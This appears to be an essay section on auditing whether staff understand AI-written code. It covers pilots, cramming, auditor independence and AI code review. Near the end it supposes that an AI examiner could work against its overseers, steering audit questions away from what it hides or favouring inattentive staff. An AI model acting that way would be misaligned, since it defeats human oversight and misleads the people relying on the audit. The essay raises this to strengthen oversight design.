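*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. The typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before, and still left comments in about three reviews a month. The share of changes that the company later had to reverse did not rise, although an auditor who looked only at comment counts would suspect that reviewers had stopped paying attention. The steady reversal rate is some evidence that the approvals were sound, or that automatic review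 made up for less human attention. It does not show that the reviewers understood the changes, because code can work for months without anyone understanding it.

Evidence that someone checked code can be misleading. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, typing and gaze of 36 people as they completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a defect that the available checks did not catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not expose the problem or misread evidence of it. A log of their work would have shown testing and inspection even when they missed a defect, and asking them how well they understood the code would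 have done little to reveal what they had missed.

Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that only 26% of respondents to a November 2026 survey were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. This suggests that many developers know they have a problem, but some of the confident 26% may be wrong, which is a reason for caution about surveys.

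The amount of AI use is also a poor measure of understanding. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* points out that a person can delegate heavily and still understand the result, while one important component that nobody understands can cause serious trouble. Bodkin and colleagues accept these limits and would use review records, and transcripts of how staff work with AI agents, only to decide which contributions to audit. Companies should keep to that use, because developers who know that their comments count as evidence of understanding can easily write more of them.

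### The lack of a pilot

No company has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over about three months, which would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions deserve to fail. The pilot would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, and a bad result would not stop any releases. At about 45 auditor hours per contribution, a company could examine only a small fraction of its work this way.

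One condition for success is that two auditors, grading separately, agree on at least 90% of their ratings. This may not be a strict test, because two auditors who each pass 95% of topics and choose the other 5% at random would still agree on about 90% of all topics. A measure that allows for chance, such as the Krippendorff's alpha used for the grading panel at New York University, would be more informative.

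Bodkin and colleagues also concede that if the pilot finds no gaps in understanding, this could mean either that the staff understand their work well or that the audit is bad at finding gaps. A test modeled on planted errors could distinguish these explanations. A few volunteers could study an AI's summary of a contribution they had not worked on, then attend an audit as if they had done the work. If the auditors passed them, the audit would be too easy.

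### Cramming and rehearsed answers

A team could prepare for an audit by having an AI explain the work and drill them on likely questions. Bodkin and colleagues use short notice and unpredictable follow-up questions to make this difficult. They also forbid the company to punish anyone for a poor result, so that staff have less reason to bluff.

These measures will help, but short notice is less effective now that a developer could learn a good deal from a capable AI tutor in two days. The team learns something by cramming, as a student does by rehearsing for a viva, but the auditors then underestimate how often people approve work they do not understand. The auditors can look for records from the time of the approval, but an AI can write convincing records, just as it can write a student's reflective diary. They can also ask the team to admit what it learned after the approval, but a team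 whose release is at stake has a reason to say nothing, even if nobody will lose their job.

Expecting an audit might also lead people to study their work before approving it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more carefully. If audits have this effect in AI companies, they could help more by preventing people from approving work they don't understand than by detecting such approvals afterwards. The proposed pilot could test for this effect only through participants' own reports of whether their behaviour had changed.

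### Team and individual understanding

Auditors could blame engineers for problems their managers created by demanding more output than anyone could read. Bodkin and colleagues respond by making a manager or executive responsible for the remedy, and by grading the team's combined knowledge. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that responsibility should follow control, so a person who never had the time or information to check an AI should not be blamed for its mistakes.

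Practitioners give much the same advice. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by people who work in software. It recommends measuring understanding by team and using the results only to decide where to share knowledge, not in individual performance reviews. In the words of one source, "individual scores should not be tracked or reported". The reasoning is that people who expect a bad score to hurt their careers will hide what they do not know. These are practitioners' opinions, and nobody has compared team measurement with individual measurement, but the advice suits an audit, which depends on people admitting gaps in their understanding.

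Under the proposed rules, a team passes if one person can explain each important aspect, even if the same person explains all of them, so a pass can hide the team's reliance on that person. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* treats code that only one member can explain as a warning sign, because the team loses its understanding of the code when that person leaves. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that, after a departure, a team should have about two months to recover the missing knowledge of an important system. To catch the problem earlier, a practitioner in Tavantzis's review would check every quarter whether two engineers can explain each frequently changed file that AI helped to write. Auditors could report how many people were able to answer on each topic, without naming them.

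Some jobs also require individual understanding. Members of a research group can ask the colleague who knows the answer, but someone with only minutes to decide whether to stop an AI agent needs to understand the situation personally. A company should therefore test such people individually, as regulators do with nuclear operators, while still keeping the results of ordinary team audits out of pay and promotion decisions.

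### Commercial pressure and auditors' independence

A failed audit could delay a release while a competitor goes ahead, so companies will be tempted to weaken the standard. The easiest way would be to replace audits with the short reports that explain why no audit is necessary. Under the proposal, a review board tracks how often this happens, and auditors cannot cancel the randomly selected audits. Publishing the number of audits and failures would make it harder for companies to weaken the standard unnoticed.

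Independence is harder to achieve. External auditors may depend on an AI company for income or continued access to its systems, and there are so few such companies that losing one client could be serious. Internal auditors answer to managers who want the release to go ahead. Bodkin and colleagues propose rotating auditors and excluding anyone who worked on or supervised the contribution. They think the strongest solution is compulsory external audits in which the company cannot choose its auditor. This seems right, because voluntary audits are likely to be weakest when competition is fiercest. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which would remove one practical obstacle, but neither commitment includes testing what the staff understand.

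### Whether AI review could replace human understanding

The most fundamental objection is that people may no longer need to understand the work if AI can check it. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% of 377 engineers and managers said their organisations already relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

Osmani argues that having a person carefully read every line is no longer the only way to review code, and not always the best. Osmani still wants a person to own the decision to release the code, and thinks how much that person needs to read depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and how hard it is to undo a failure that the checks miss. Osmani helps build a coding tool and acknowledges that this is not a neutral position.

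There is good evidence that AI review is useful. At Anthropic, an automatic reviewer examines nearly every code change, and engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as wrong. The company also found that automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. These bugs had all got past the existing checks, including human reviewers, so AI can find faults that people miss, which is a strong argument for using both. Before removing human reviewers, a company would also need to know how many faults they catch that the AI would miss, which this result does not measure.

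Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review cannot replace human understanding until there is a strong, evidence-based argument that this is safe. That seems too strict for ordinary software. If a faulty web page takes five minutes to restore, a company can reasonably rely on tests and AI review, and the steady rate of reversals at the company that doubled its output supports this. AI research is different by Osmani's own criteria. A flaw in training code can pass into the finished model, where it may be impossible to detect and expensive to remove, because the company must retrain the model. If the flaw also affects the AI reviewer, more review by that AI will not help.

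### When an AI sets or marks the audit

Each audit takes 45 hours, so companies will want to give part of the job to an AI. Some developers already do something similar on a small scale. In one practice from Tavantzis's review, a coding agent quizzes developers about generated code and blocks the change until they can explain it. Such a quiz could cover every contribution and may well make people read more carefully.

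Using it as evidence of human oversight is riskier, because the AI would then help decide whether people understand AI well enough to supervise it. The simplest danger is a shared mistake. Suppose that, in the invented audit, an AI had written both the ranking program and a document incorrectly stating that the program leaves out unfinished trials. The team leader repeats this claim, and an AI examiner working from the same document marks the answer as correct. Using a different model helps only to the extent that it makes different errors, and leading models often make the same errors.

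An AI examiner would also be easier to prepare for. A team could ask a copy of the same model which questions it would set about the contribution, then rehearse the answers. If the system under review were working against its overseers, it could also steer the questions away from anything it was hiding, or give good marks to the people least likely to notice. No evidence shows an AI doing this in an audit, but audits exist partly to guard against such behaviour, so their design should account for it.

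Human auditors do not fully solve the problem. Bodkin and colleagues let them use AI to learn about a contribution, as long as they run the meeting and grade it from their own understanding. But an auditor with a few days to understand months of work may rely on an AI summary, perhaps the same one the team read. The review board is supposed to look for auditors who depend too heavily on AI, and could do so by occasionally testing an auditor, without AI access, on the contribution they have just audited.

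Questions whose answers anyone can check are a better defence than a ban on AI. An auditor can ask the team to predict what the ranking program will do with an unfinished trial, then run the program on one. The result shows whether the prediction was right, whether a person or an AI suggested the question, as long as the program runs on a system that the AI under review does not control. This works less well for questions about why a team chose a design, which still need a human judge. A company could therefore use AI quizzes widely to find likely gaps, and have people audit a random sample of contributions without seeing the AI's marks. The sample should include work that the AI passed, because otherwise no one would notice when the AI missed a team's lack of understanding.
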